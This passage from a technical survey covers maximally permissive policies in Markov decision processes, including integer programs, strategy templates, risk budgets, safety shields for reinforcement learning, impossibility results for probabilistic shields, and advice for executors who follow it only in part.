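A different construction does show that their problem is NP-hard. It starts from a standard NP-hard problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a network with no link between any two of them. Each point becomes a state with two actions that end the process, one earning 100 and the other 95. Each link becomes a state with a single action, which earns −20 and leads to either of the two linked points with equal probability.

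At $\varepsilon=0.05$ and without discounting, the planner may permit the 95 at any point considered on its own. From a link, the optimum is 80, so the worst case must be at least 76. Permitting the 95 at one end of the link gives a worst case of 77.5, which is acceptable, but permitting it at both ends gives 75, which is too low. The largest ε-optimal policy therefore permits the 95 at a largest set of points, no two of which are linked. Finding such a set is NP-hard and a proposed policy is easy to check, so the problem is NP-complete, as Milani Fard and Pineau suspected.

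### The integer program

Dräger and colleagues find the best rule with a mixed integer program much like Milani Fard and Pineau's, with the same variables $x(s,a)$ and $V(s)$. For fixed sets and static penalties, the program minimises

$$\sum_{s}\sum_a\psi(s,a)\big(1-x(s,a)\big)-V(s_0),$$

where the sum covers the executor's states and $s_0$ is the initial state. After rescaling, all totals are below 1, so with whole-number penalties the last term only breaks ties. The main constraints are

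$$V(s_0)\ge b,\qquad \sum_a x(s,a)\ge 1,$$

$$V(s)\le r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+1-x(s,a)\quad\text{in the executor's states,}$$

$$V(s)\le r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\quad\text{in the environment's states.}$$

The first constraint requires the total to be at least $b$, and it applies only to the initial state. The next two work as they do in Milani Fard and Pineau's program, except that the constant 1 is now large enough to make the inequality hold automatically for a forbidden action. The last constraint has no such term because the planner cannot forbid any of the environment's actions.

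Without discounting, the program can satisfy these constraints with worst-case totals that are too high. If a permitted action earns nothing and returns to the same state, its constraint is only $V(s)\le V(s)$, so the program could assign a high worst-case total to a state where the executor can repeat that action forever and earn nothing. Dräger and colleagues prevent this by giving each state a rank. If a state has a positive worst-case total, each permitted action must either earn a reward at once or have some chance of leading to a state with a lower rank. Ranks cannot keep falling forever, so the executor cannot put off the reward indefinitely.

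For dynamic penalties, the program also tracks $Z(s)$, the largest expected penalty from each state. If $\ell(s)$ is the total price of the actions forbidden in an executor state $s$, then

$$Z(s)\ge \ell(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)Z(s')-C\big(1-x(s,a)\big),$$

where the large constant $C$ switches off the constraint for forbidden actions. The environment's states have the same constraint without $\ell(s)$ and the last term. The program then minimises $Z(s_0)$.

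The solver finds a series of improving solutions, each of them sound, so a planner short of time can stop it early and still have a valid guarantee, though perhaps with more restrictions than necessary.

### What the program found

Dräger and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. For the largest version of each, the table compares the time needed to find a single policy with the time needed to find the most permissive rule, using the Gurobi solver.

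| Task | States | Single policy (seconds) | Most permissive rule (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching agreement in a sensor network | 1,240 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Trading futures | 21,593 | 2.20 | 208.95 |
| Choosing data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | 0.93 | 47.62 |
| Deploying cloud services | 34,953 | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| Limiting selfish use of a local power grid | 62,245 | 5.64 | 19.40 |
| Forming a team | 96,666 | 0.83 | 3.84 |

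The number of states predicts the running time poorly. The trading task took over 50 times as long as team formation, which has more than four times as many states. The choice of solver matters too. Another solver, CPLEX, needed about three minutes for team formation and did not finish the larger trading task within five minutes. It also sometimes reported a rule as optimal when a better one existed.

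In the trading task, the investor had to earn at least 90% of the maximum expected profit in a hostile market that could periodically ban investments. The most permissive rule that met this requirement had a penalty of 1. It made the investor buy shares at once and left every later choice free. A planner could not tell from the optimal policy alone that the first decision was the one that mattered.

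In the power grid task, users are supposed to follow a protocol that spreads out demand, and the planner restricts one user who may be tempted to ignore it. Tightening the requirement from at most a 10% chance of deviation to at most 1% raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

For the phone app, the planner set the penalties so that the best rule always left at least two data sources available, in case one failed. This is better than maximising the number of permissions, because ten options in one state do not help an executor that has lost its only option in another.

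### When the planner knows only a range of probabilities

The guarantee so far assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Huynh and colleagues replace them with intervals and require the rule to meet the requirement for every combination of probabilities within those intervals. This adds a third source of uncertainty, besides the executor and the environment, although their model does not include the environment as a separate player.

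In their example, a robot has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.65. A fast action gets there directly with probability $0.78\pm\epsilon$. A medium action is safer, but the robot has to use it twice, so the uncertainty applies twice. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the fast action succeeds at least 68% of the time, so the planner can permit it. However, the planner has to forbid the medium action at the start. If better data reduce $\epsilon$ to 0.05, or the requirement drops to 0.6, the planner can permit both. More data can therefore give the executor more freedom even when the average estimates stay the same.

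In the integer program, each permitted action now has to satisfy

$$V(s)\le\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains all the probability distributions that fit the intervals. If the planner knew the values of the next states, it could find the minimum easily by giving as much probability as possible to the worst states. But those values depend on the permissions, which the program is still choosing.

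Huynh and colleagues give two ways to handle the minimum. The first adds one constraint to the program for each extreme point of $\mathcal P(s,a)$, where as many probabilities as possible are at the ends of their intervals. This works because the minimum always occurs at an extreme point, but the number of these points can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. The second uses linear programming duality to replace the minimum with a few extra variables and constraints for each possible next state.

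In a 640-state model of aircraft collision avoidance, the first version had 2.8 million constraints and took 145.4 seconds, while the second had about 60,000 constraints and took 4.3 seconds. But the first version was usually faster when each action had few possible outcomes.

The faster version solved the largest model, which had 113,036 states, in 3.2 seconds, but a vehicle navigation model with only 567 states took 43 minutes. This is probably because the large model contains very few choices. It has only 88 more state-action pairs than states, so almost every state offers a single action, while the vehicle model has nearly three actions per state.

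Across the four test problems, the rules permitted between 67% and 99.98% of the actions in states where the executor had a choice. A single policy would permit between 24% and 50%. These percentages depend on how demanding the requirements were, so they don't show that robust guarantees generally require forbidding few actions.

### Tasks that never end

Some requirements have no final total. For example, a warehouse robot may have to keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs, or it may enter a dangerous area only a limited number of times. A fixed set of permitted actions works poorly for such tasks. If the robot may wait, the worst-case executor waits forever, so the planner has to forbid waiting altogether, even though a short wait does no harm.

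A strategy template is a more flexible kind of rule. It can contain three types of condition:

- The executor must never take certain unsafe actions.
- It may take certain other actions only finitely often.
- If it keeps coming back to certain states, it must keep taking at least one action from a given group.

With the last condition, the robot may wait as often as it likes, provided that it always gets moving again eventually.

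*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier et al., 2026) extends these rules to games in which both players move at the same time. In one example, a robot has to enter a green cell alone while another robot moves around the same small grid. If the first robot's moves are predictable, the second can always counter them. The template therefore requires the first robot to give both directions a positive probability, but does not fix the probabilities.

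The probability of taking a required action must not shrink too quickly from one visit to the next. If the executor takes the action with probability 1/2 on the first visit, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, there is about a 29% chance that it never does so. Anand and colleagues rule this out by requiring the probabilities to add up to infinity over an endless series of visits. For actions that the executor may take only finitely often, the sum must be finite.

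For pure safety tasks, in which the executor must stay inside a safe region with certainty, their template is maximally permissive: it includes every policy that succeeds. The difficulty in the two-stage example does not arise here, because permitting one safe action does not use up slack needed to permit another. An action is unsafe if it can lead out of the region from which the executor can still stay safe, whatever else the planner permits. The templates for visiting a region repeatedly and for eventually staying in one for good are sound but leave out some successful policies.

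A planner can also combine templates easily by computing one for each task and imposing all their conditions together, as long as these leave enough actions in every state. Anand and colleagues tested this on four games by adding randomly chosen tasks. When both the old task and the new one required repeated visits, the templates conflicted in at most 36% of cases. Conflicts were more common when a task required the executor to settle in a region. A conflict shows only that this way of combining the templates failed, and the tasks may still be compatible.

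The drawback is that a template requires more of the executor than a set of permitted actions does. An observer can see at once when an executor takes a forbidden action, but can't establish from any finite period of observation that a waiting executor will never move again. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a program that the engineer can inspect than to a person whose habits the planner can only observe.

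### Treating risk as a budget

Templates of this kind guarantee success with probability 1, which is often too demanding. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a limit on the risk of failure. A parity game is a general model of endless tasks that covers both repeated visits and limits on how often something may happen.

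The paper's example is a robot that has to keep maintaining machines in a factory. It starts at one of two locations with equal probability. From each, it can take a safe path or a risky one, on which it gets stuck half the time. The robot must succeed with probability at least 0.75. If the planner permits the risky path at both locations, the worst executor always takes it and succeeds only half the time. A set-valued policy can therefore permit the risky path at one location but not both.

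Baier and colleagues instead assign each state a number $f(s)$ between 0 and 1, which limits the probability of failure from that state. States in which the robot has already failed get 1, and the initial state gets at most 0.25. The executor may choose any probabilities $\sigma(a)$ for its actions that satisfy

$$f(s)\ \ge\ \sum_a\sigma(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s').$$

In the environment's states, the same condition must hold for each action. The expected value of $f$ then never rises, whatever the environment does. Since $f$ starts at 0.25 or less and equals 1 after a failure, the probability of failure is at most 0.25.

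If both locations get $f=0.25$ and the factory gets 0, the executor may take the risky path with a probability of up to one half at either location. If the first location gets 0.5 and the second gets 0, the executor may choose freely at the first but must take the safe path at the second. The planner can thus divide the same risk budget in different ways. Once it has, the executor can check each decision by looking only at the possible next states. The executor may also use memory and choose differently each time it visits a state, which the multi-strategies of Dräger and colleagues do not allow.

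A second part of the rule, a strategy template, ensures that the robot does its job as long as it has not got stuck. In the example, the template requires the robot to keep maintaining the machines and allows it only finitely many visits to a high-radiation area.

Baier and colleagues find the numbers $f(s)$ by starting from one successful policy and solving a linear program that gives the executor as much freedom as possible around it. This avoids the yes-or-no variables that make the earlier programs slow, but a different starting policy might give a more permissive rule. On models with up to 30,003 states and endless tasks, the calculation took at most about 67 seconds, not counting the time to find the starting policy.

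They then tested whether this freedom was useful. A simulated robot crossed a grid with puddles where it could get stuck, and at each step it received random measurements of the wear each possible move would cause. The starting policy ignored wear and succeeded with a probability of about 0.86. By choosing the gentlest moves that the rule allowed, the robot reduced wear by 40% without lowering the guaranteed probability of success. The reduction was larger when the planner accepted a higher risk.

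Complete freedom to choose moves would not have reduced wear much further. The wear for each move was a random number between 1 and 10, so a policy that ignores wear averages 5.5. Always choosing the lowest of four such numbers would average 2.8, which is 49% less. At least in this simulation, the robot could get most of the benefit of free choice while keeping the original guarantee.

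## Blocking unsafe choices while the executor acts

So far, the planner has fixed the permitted actions before the executor starts. It can also use a mechanism called a shield to check each proposed action just before it takes effect. If the shield catches every dangerous action, the planner doesn't need to predict what the executor will do, or even know how it makes decisions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed shields for programs that learn by trial and error and may try almost anything early in training.

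### When harm must never happen

The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A program learns when to open and close the inlet valve so that the heater uses little energy. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

Up to 6 litres can flow in during the three seconds after the valve opens, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain before a closed valve could reopen.

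The planner finds these limits by solving a game in which the environment may choose any flow rates within the stated ranges. Let $W$ be the set of states from which the executor can avoid harm forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits

$$\Pi(s)=\{a:\ \text{every state that can follow } a \text{ in } s \text{ belongs to } W\}.$$

Every state in $W$ has at least one action that cannot lead outside $W$, and the shield permits only such actions, so a process that starts in $W$ never leaves it. The shield also blocks no action needlessly, because a blocked action can lead outside $W$, where some course of events that the model allows will cause harm no matter what the executor does next. As with the safety templates of Anand and colleagues, permitting one safe action never makes another unsafe, so the planner can judge each action separately and still get both guarantees.

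The shield can block harmless actions if its model includes inflows that never occur. If the true inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, for example, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but the shield still blocks it. However, the planner needs only the possible flow rates, not their probabilities.

### Offering a set or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the executor a list of safe actions before it chooses. This is a set-valued policy whose sets may depend on recent events, such as how long a valve has been open. A post-posed shield waits for the executor to propose an action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works even if the executor's policy is already fixed, and the executor doesn't need to know that the shield exists. The executor can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action.

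Correcting an action complicates learning, because the program needs a reward to record for the action it proposed but never took. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest recording either a penalty or the reward that the replacement action earned. In both cases the program may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares programs trained with a preemptive shield, which offers a set of safe actions, with programs that got a post-posed shield, which corrects unsafe choices, only after training. The programs trained with a shield performed better. They had learned to make the most of the safe actions, while the shield kept interrupting the strategies the other programs had learned. But the groups differed in both the type of shield and when they got it, so the comparison doesn't show that offering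 a set of safe actions is better than correcting choices during training.

### Tolerating a small risk

Sometimes no available action is perfectly safe, or the safe ones leave the executor unable to do its job. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore allows a small probability of harm. A self-driving taxi, for example, might have to keep its chance of a collision below 0.5%.

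Let $R_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and let $R_{\min}(s,a)$ be the lowest probability if the executor takes action $a$ first. Their δ-shield permits an action if

$$\delta\,R_{\min}(s,a)\le R_{\min}(s),$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\delta=1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, at $\delta=0.5$ it permits actions with up to twice the minimum risk, and at $\delta=0$ it permits everything.

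The shield helped a program that was learning to play Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the program won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it, and with four ghosts it never won. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player.

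The δ-shield does not guarantee any particular level of safety, because $R_{\min}(s,a)$ assumes that the executor makes the safest choices after $a$, just as $Q^*$ assumes optimal choices. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still cause harm with high probability.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the executor can act carefully, with no immediate risk, or hastily, with a 10% chance of harm. The third step carries a 10% chance of harm whatever the executor does. If the limit on total risk is 0.2, the executor can act hastily once, for a total risk of $1-0.9^2=0.19$, but not twice, which would raise it to $1-0.9^3=0.271$.

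At each of the first two steps, the minimum risk is 0.19 after a hasty action and 0.1 after a careful one. A $\delta$-shield therefore permits haste at both steps if $\delta$ is at most 0.526 and at neither step if $\delta$ is higher, so no setting permits exactly one hasty action. The problem gets worse in longer processes. If there were ten such choices before the final step, an executor who was always hasty would cause harm with probability 0.69, yet every action would pass the test at $\delta=0.5$.

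As in the two-stage example, a shield with memory could solve this problem by permitting haste at the second step only after a careful first step. But memory is not enough when the choices the executor faces depend on chance.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues prove this with an example in which the process goes left or right with equal probability. On each side, the executor can take a safe action or one that is certain to cause harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5.

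| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Risky | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield never interferes with an executor whose policy is within the limit. If the process goes left and the executor proposes the risky action, the shield has to permit it, because this executor might have acted safely on the right. By the same argument, it has to permit the risky action on the right. But then an executor who takes the risky action on both sides is certain to cause harm. Any shield that keeps every executor within the limit must therefore interfere with some executors who were already within it.

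Remembering past steps doesn't help, because they don't show what the executor would have done on the other side. The result also holds for every other limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.1, for example, the process could reach the fork one time in five and otherwise end harmlessly. At a limit of zero, the risky action is unacceptable on either side, whatever the executor would do on the other. This is why the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can give both guarantees.

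The theorem applies to shields that have to work without knowing the executor's whole policy in advance. If the planner could inspect that policy, it could calculate the risk. Without this knowledge, a planner that tolerates no risk can still ensure full safety and leave safe executors full freedom, but one that tolerates some risk has to give up one or the other.

### Keeping a tally of risk

Heck and colleagues define two shields that each keep one of the guarantees. Both take the executor's choice $d$ as input, which gives a probability for each action. If the executor proposes a single action, that action has probability 1. Let $R_{\min}(s,d)$ be the average of $R_{\min}(s,a)$ weighted by these probabilities.

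The optimistic shield keeps a running total of how far the executor's choices have raised the risk above the minimum:

$$\text{risk tally}=\sum_k p_k\big(R_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-R_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

Here $s_k$ and $d_k$ are the state and choice at step $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability of reaching that point given the executor's earlier choices. The shield permits a choice as long as the tally stays at or below $\nu-R_{\min}(s_0)$, where $\nu$ is the limit. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions. This is in effect equivalent to assuming that the executor would have acted as safely as possible on every path the process did not take.

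The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption. It uses $R_{\max}$, the highest probability of harm that any policy can cause, and records how far the executor's choices have lowered it:

$$\text{safety tally}=\sum_k p_k\big(R_{\max}(s_k)-R_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\big).$$

This shield permits a risky choice only if the tally, including that choice, is at least $R_{\max}(s_0)-\nu$.

In the three-step example, the minimum risk is 0.1, the maximum is 0.271 and the limit is 0.2. Suppose the executor proposes to toss a coin between haste and care at the first step. The risk tally is $0.5\times0.19+0.5\times0.1-0.1=0.045$. This is below the optimistic shield's limit of 0.1, so that shield permits the coin toss. The pessimistic shield requires a safety tally of at least 0.071. If the executor is always hasty after the coin toss, the total risk is $0.5\times0.271+0.5\times0.19=0.2305$. The safety tally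 is then only $0.271-0.2305=0.0405$, so the pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss. Choosing care for certain would give a safety tally of 0.081, after which the executor could choose freely at the second step.

The example also shows how the optimistic shield can fail. Suppose the executor tosses the coin and is then always hasty at the second step. If the coin comes up careful, the tally rises from 0.045 to 0.09. If it comes up hasty, the tally rises to 0.0855, slightly less because the process may already have ended in harm. Both tallies are below 0.1, so the shield permits everything. But the overall risk is 0.2305, because each tally leaves out the extra risk that the executor would have taken after the other result.

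At the fork, the optimistic shield permits both risky actions and the pessimistic shield blocks both. In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with an executor whose policy is within the limit, and the pessimistic shield keeps every executor within the limit.

People rarely state the probabilities behind their choices, so a shield would have to treat each action they propose as certain. If the shield keeps every executor within the limit, that guarantee would still hold, because an executor who randomises is equivalent to one picked at random from executors who do not. However, the shield might block a risky action that would have been acceptable as part of a random choice.

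### Permitting as much as safety allows

The pessimistic shield often blocks more than it has to. At the fork, a shield could safely permit the risky action on one side. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it keeps every executor within the limit and cannot permit any further policy without losing this guarantee. There are usually many saturated shields, and they resemble Milani Fard and Pineau's non-augmentable policies. Unlike the optimally permissive multi-strategies of Dräger and colleagues, they do not depend on a score for permissiveness.

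At the fork, the planner can pick any number $p$ between 0 and 1. The shield then permits the risky action with a probability of at most $p$ on the left and at most $1-p$ on the right. The total risk is at most

$$\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12.$$

With $p=1$, the executor has complete freedom on the left and none on the right. With $p=0.5$, it may take the risky action half the time on either side, but an executor that never randomises can't take it at all.

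Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but their proof does not give a general way to compute one. They also show that, of the two shields that keep tallies, the optimistic one permits every choice that at least one saturated shield permits, and the pessimistic one permits only choices that all saturated shields permit.

### Building a shield from experience

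The planner still has to decide which safe choices to allow the executor. Heck and colleagues base this decision on the executor's past choices. Their offline method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the choices the executor wanted to make. It tentatively permits each choice, along with the steps leading up to it, and calculates the highest risk any executor could then cause. If this risk exceeds the limit, the method leaves the choice out.

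If the log from the fork contains the risky action on the left and then the one on the right, the method permits the first and rejects the second. The order of the log therefore matters, and an unimportant early choice can use up risk that the executor would later have preferred to take elsewhere. The result always agrees with some saturated shield on the choices in the log.

The online method needs no log at the start. It updates the shield after each episode (one complete run of the process). The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the executor proposes it, but may permit it from the next episode on.

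Permitting a safe new choice immediately would break the guarantee. Suppose the process goes left at the fork and the executor proposes the risky action. The shield has permitted nothing risky on the right, so it could safely add this action. But if the process had gone right instead, the shield could have added the risky action there for the same reason. An executor who always takes the risky action would then cause harm every time, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own.

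Heck and colleagues also build memoryless shields, whose decisions depend only on the current state. If the executor doesn't randomise, such a shield is the same as a set-valued policy. It learns faster because each decision applies to a state regardless of how the process reached it, but it cannot allow an action on the condition that earlier behaviour was careful.

### What the experiments found

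Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks: a robot crossing a slippery corridor with a pit, a device serving requests until its battery runs out, and drone delivery on a small and a large grid. Each task had a greedy executor that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that picked actions at random. With three executors and three limits for each task, there were 36 combinations.

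Every task had a policy with no risk. The original δ-shield limits the ratio of an action's risk to the lowest achievable risk, so for any $\delta$ above zero it permitted only risk-free actions, as the classical shield does. Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks instead.

In the table, the first figure for each shield is the probability of harm, and the second is the share of the executor's choices that the shield permitted. Probabilities above the limit are in bold.

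| Task and executor | Limit | Harm without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corridor, greedy | 20% | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 93.6% | 12.5%; 96.8% | 12.5%; 73.5% |
| Corridor, random | 20% | 73.3% | 0%; 11.6% | 0%; 11.6% | 19.9%; 19.0% | 20.0%; 21.5% | 0%; 11.6% |
| Battery, greedy | 1% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | **47.9%**; 100% | 1.0%; 79.0% | 1.0%; 79.2% | 0.9%; 79.4% |
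| Battery, greedy | 20% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | **47.9%**; 100% | 6.2%; 87.0% | 9.7%; 90.8% | 15.5%; 92.4% |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | **24.0%**; 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% | 20.0%; 65.6% | 5.4%; 23.9% |
| Small drone grid, random | 5% | 96.2% | 0%; 72.2% | **5.2%**; 83.9% | 0%; 72.3% | 0%; 72.2% | 0.6%; 74.9% |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% | 20.0%; 74.3% | 0%; 16.0% |

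The greedy executor in the corridor stayed within the 20% limit without a shield, so ideally a shield would not have blocked any of its choices. The classical shield permitted only 2% of the executor's choices, or one in a 50-step episode. The offline shield permitted 96.8% while guaranteeing that every executor would stay within the limit.

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the battery task with a limit of 1%, it blocked nothing and left the greedy executor's risk at 47.9%. But on the large drone grid, it stayed within the 20% limit and permitted more than the shields with a guarantee. It can therefore work well with a particular executor, but the planner has to test it with that executor first.

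The shields that keep tallies helped little in practice. The pessimistic shield allowed about as much as the classical one. In the corridor with the 20% limit, the optimistic shield allowed every choice the random executor made, and harm occurred in about 73% of runs, the same as without a shield.

Whether memory helped depended on the task. On the large drone grid, the memoryless shield gave the greedy executor no more freedom than the classical shield, while the offline shield permitted 74.3% of the executor's choices. But with the random executor on the small grid, the memoryless shield permitted slightly more than the offline shield. A random executor seldom repeats a long sequence of steps, so a shield that records whole histories probably has few chances to use those records.

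The offline shields used a million steps of past behaviour, although in most cases 40,000 were enough to get close to their highest permissiveness. That much data is easy to collect from a simulated robot, but not from a doctor who treats a few hundred patients. Computing time was a smaller problem. On the large drone grid, with about 87,000 states, the online shield could check roughly 900 choices per second.

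### Asking the executor how to divide the risk

The planner can get around the impossibility theorem if the executor provides more information. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) requires the executor to state a risk allowance for each possible next state with each action it chooses. Each allowance must be at least the minimum risk from its state. As in the risk budgets of Baier and colleagues, the average allowance over the next states must not exceed the current one, but here the executor divides the budget while it acts.

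At the fork, the executor starts with an allowance of 0.5. To take the risky action on the left, it assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and it does the reverse to take the risky action on the right. Taking both would require an average allowance of 1, which exceeds 0.5, so the shield rejects it. The shield can permit both acceptable policies because the executor commits to an assignment before the process moves randomly to the left or right.

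In tests on grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, learning programs with this shield stayed within their limits throughout training. They learned more slowly than unshielded programs, especially when the most direct route to the goal was too dangerous. A program can easily output an allowance for each possible next state, but a doctor or a warehouse worker would find it hard to do so before every decision.

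### When the planner does not know the model

All these guarantees depend on the model being accurate. In the water-tank example, if the inflow ever exceeds the assumed 2 litres per second, the method of Alshiekh and colleagues treats the model as wrong and stops blocking anything. Heck and colleagues assume that the planner knows every transition probability exactly.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax this assumption. They use recorded transitions to estimate a set of possible probabilities for each state and action, which is wide enough to contain the true ones with high confidence. The executor's risk allowances must then satisfy

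$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\le y,$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of possible probabilities, $v(s')$ is the allowance for next state $s'$ and $y$ is the current allowance. If the executor randomises, the left side is an average over its choices. Under mild conditions, the shield permits exactly those policies that are safe for every model in the set. As more data arrive, the sets shrink and the executor gains freedom. In their experiments, an existing shield that used single estimates of the probabilities sometimes exceeded the limit.

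*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk instead of an explicit model. Its safety guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory mainly covers deterministic environments. The estimate may be least accurate early in training, when the executor is most likely to try something dangerous.

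## Advising an executor who follows only some of the advice

A planner can use a shield only if it can overrule the executor. Treatment software usually can't, because a doctor can read its suggestion and prescribe something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet work out what a planner should advise when it expects the executor to follow only part of the advice. The decisions that would be best if the executor followed all of them may then be bad advice, because a step that helps when the next one follows can do harm on its own.

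### The adherence-aware MDP

The planner knows the executor's baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. At each step, the executor follows the advice $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ with probability $\theta$ and the baseline otherwise, so its behaviour is a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(a\mid s)=\theta\,\pi_{\text{adv}}(a\mid s)+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s).$$

The planner wants the advice that maximises the return of $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. To find it, the planner builds a surrogate MDP, in which the actions are pieces of advice. Advising action $a$ in state $s$ has the following average reward and transition probabilities:

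$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\,r(s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s)\,r(s,a'),$$

$$P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)=\theta\,P(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a').$$

Since this is an ordinary MDP, standard methods solve it efficiently, and there is always a best advice that is deterministic and memoryless.

Let $V_\theta$ be the optimal value in the surrogate MDP, and let $Q_\theta(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_\theta(s')$. The Bellman equation then becomes

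$$V_\theta(s)=\theta\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,Q_\theta(s,a).$$

The planner controls only the first term, so it advises the action with the highest $Q_\theta$. This is the best action for an executor who takes it now but may ignore later advice. The chance that the executor ignores the present advice does not affect this choice. If actions do not affect the next state, the best advice is therefore the same at every adherence level. This is true of the two-stage example, and of a doctor whose patients arrive independently and need one treatment each.

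### When following half the advice is worse than following none

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example with five states and $\gamma=0.5$. The executor starts in State 1, which has a reward of 0, and moves to State 2, which has a reward of 0.1, or State 3, which has a reward of 0. From State 2 or State 3, it can move to State 4, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, or to State 5, where it receives 0 forever.

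The baseline goes through State 3 to State 4 and earns 0.5. It never visits State 2, but if it did, it would go on to State 5. State 2 could stand for a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. The planner advises going through State 2 to State 4, which earns 0.55 if the executor always complies. The planner also advises going from State 3 to State 5, which doesn't reduce the return under full compliance because the executor never reaches State 3.

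An executor who follows the advice half the time earns only 0.275. It reaches State 4 if it follows the advice at both steps or at neither, but ends up in State 5 if it follows the advice at only one of them. In general, the return is

$$0.5+\theta(\theta-0.95),$$

which is below the baseline's 0.5 for every $\theta$ between 0 and 0.95.

The loss has two causes. Sometimes the executor follows the advice to go to State 2, which the baseline handles badly, and then reverts to the baseline. At other times it ignores the first advice, reaches State 3 and follows the bad advice there. The planner can fix the second problem by using a uniformly optimal policy, which recommends State 4 from State 3. At $\theta=0.5$ this raises the return to 0.4, which is still worse than the baseline. To avoid the remaining loss, the planner has to stop recommending State 2 unless $\theta$ is above 0.9.

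| Adherence level θ | Original advice | Uniformly optimal advice | Best advice for this θ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.419 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.350 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

Advice designed for full compliance can do arbitrarily worse than the baseline at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, for example, the baseline earns 98.0, while the advice earns 98.1 under full compliance but only 80.5 at 90% adherence. This shortfall grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

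In this example the executor never loses more than half of the baseline's return, but on a longer route it can lose a larger share. Suppose the advised route requires ten correct choices in a row and the baseline gets them all wrong. An executor who starts on this route and independently follows the advice at each choice with 90% probability completes it about 35% of the time.

Partial adherence can also help. If the reward in State 5 is 2 per step instead of 0, an executor who follows the original advice half the time earns 0.775, more than by following either the advice or the baseline alone. But the advice is a poor plan under this reward, since going through State 2 to State 5 would earn 1.05. A mixture can never beat both policies if one of them is optimal.

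### Random lapses and deliberate resistance

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the mixture formula covers more than an executor who tosses a weighted coin at every step. The degree of adherence can follow any distribution with mean $\theta$, as long as it is independent from one step to the next, and the expected return of any given advice still equals the return of the mixture.

They also consider an adversary that sets the degree of adherence anywhere between $\theta$ and 1 to make the return as low as possible. The adversary may choose it in one of four ways:

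- separately for each state and time step;
- once for each state;
- once for each time step;
- once for the whole process.

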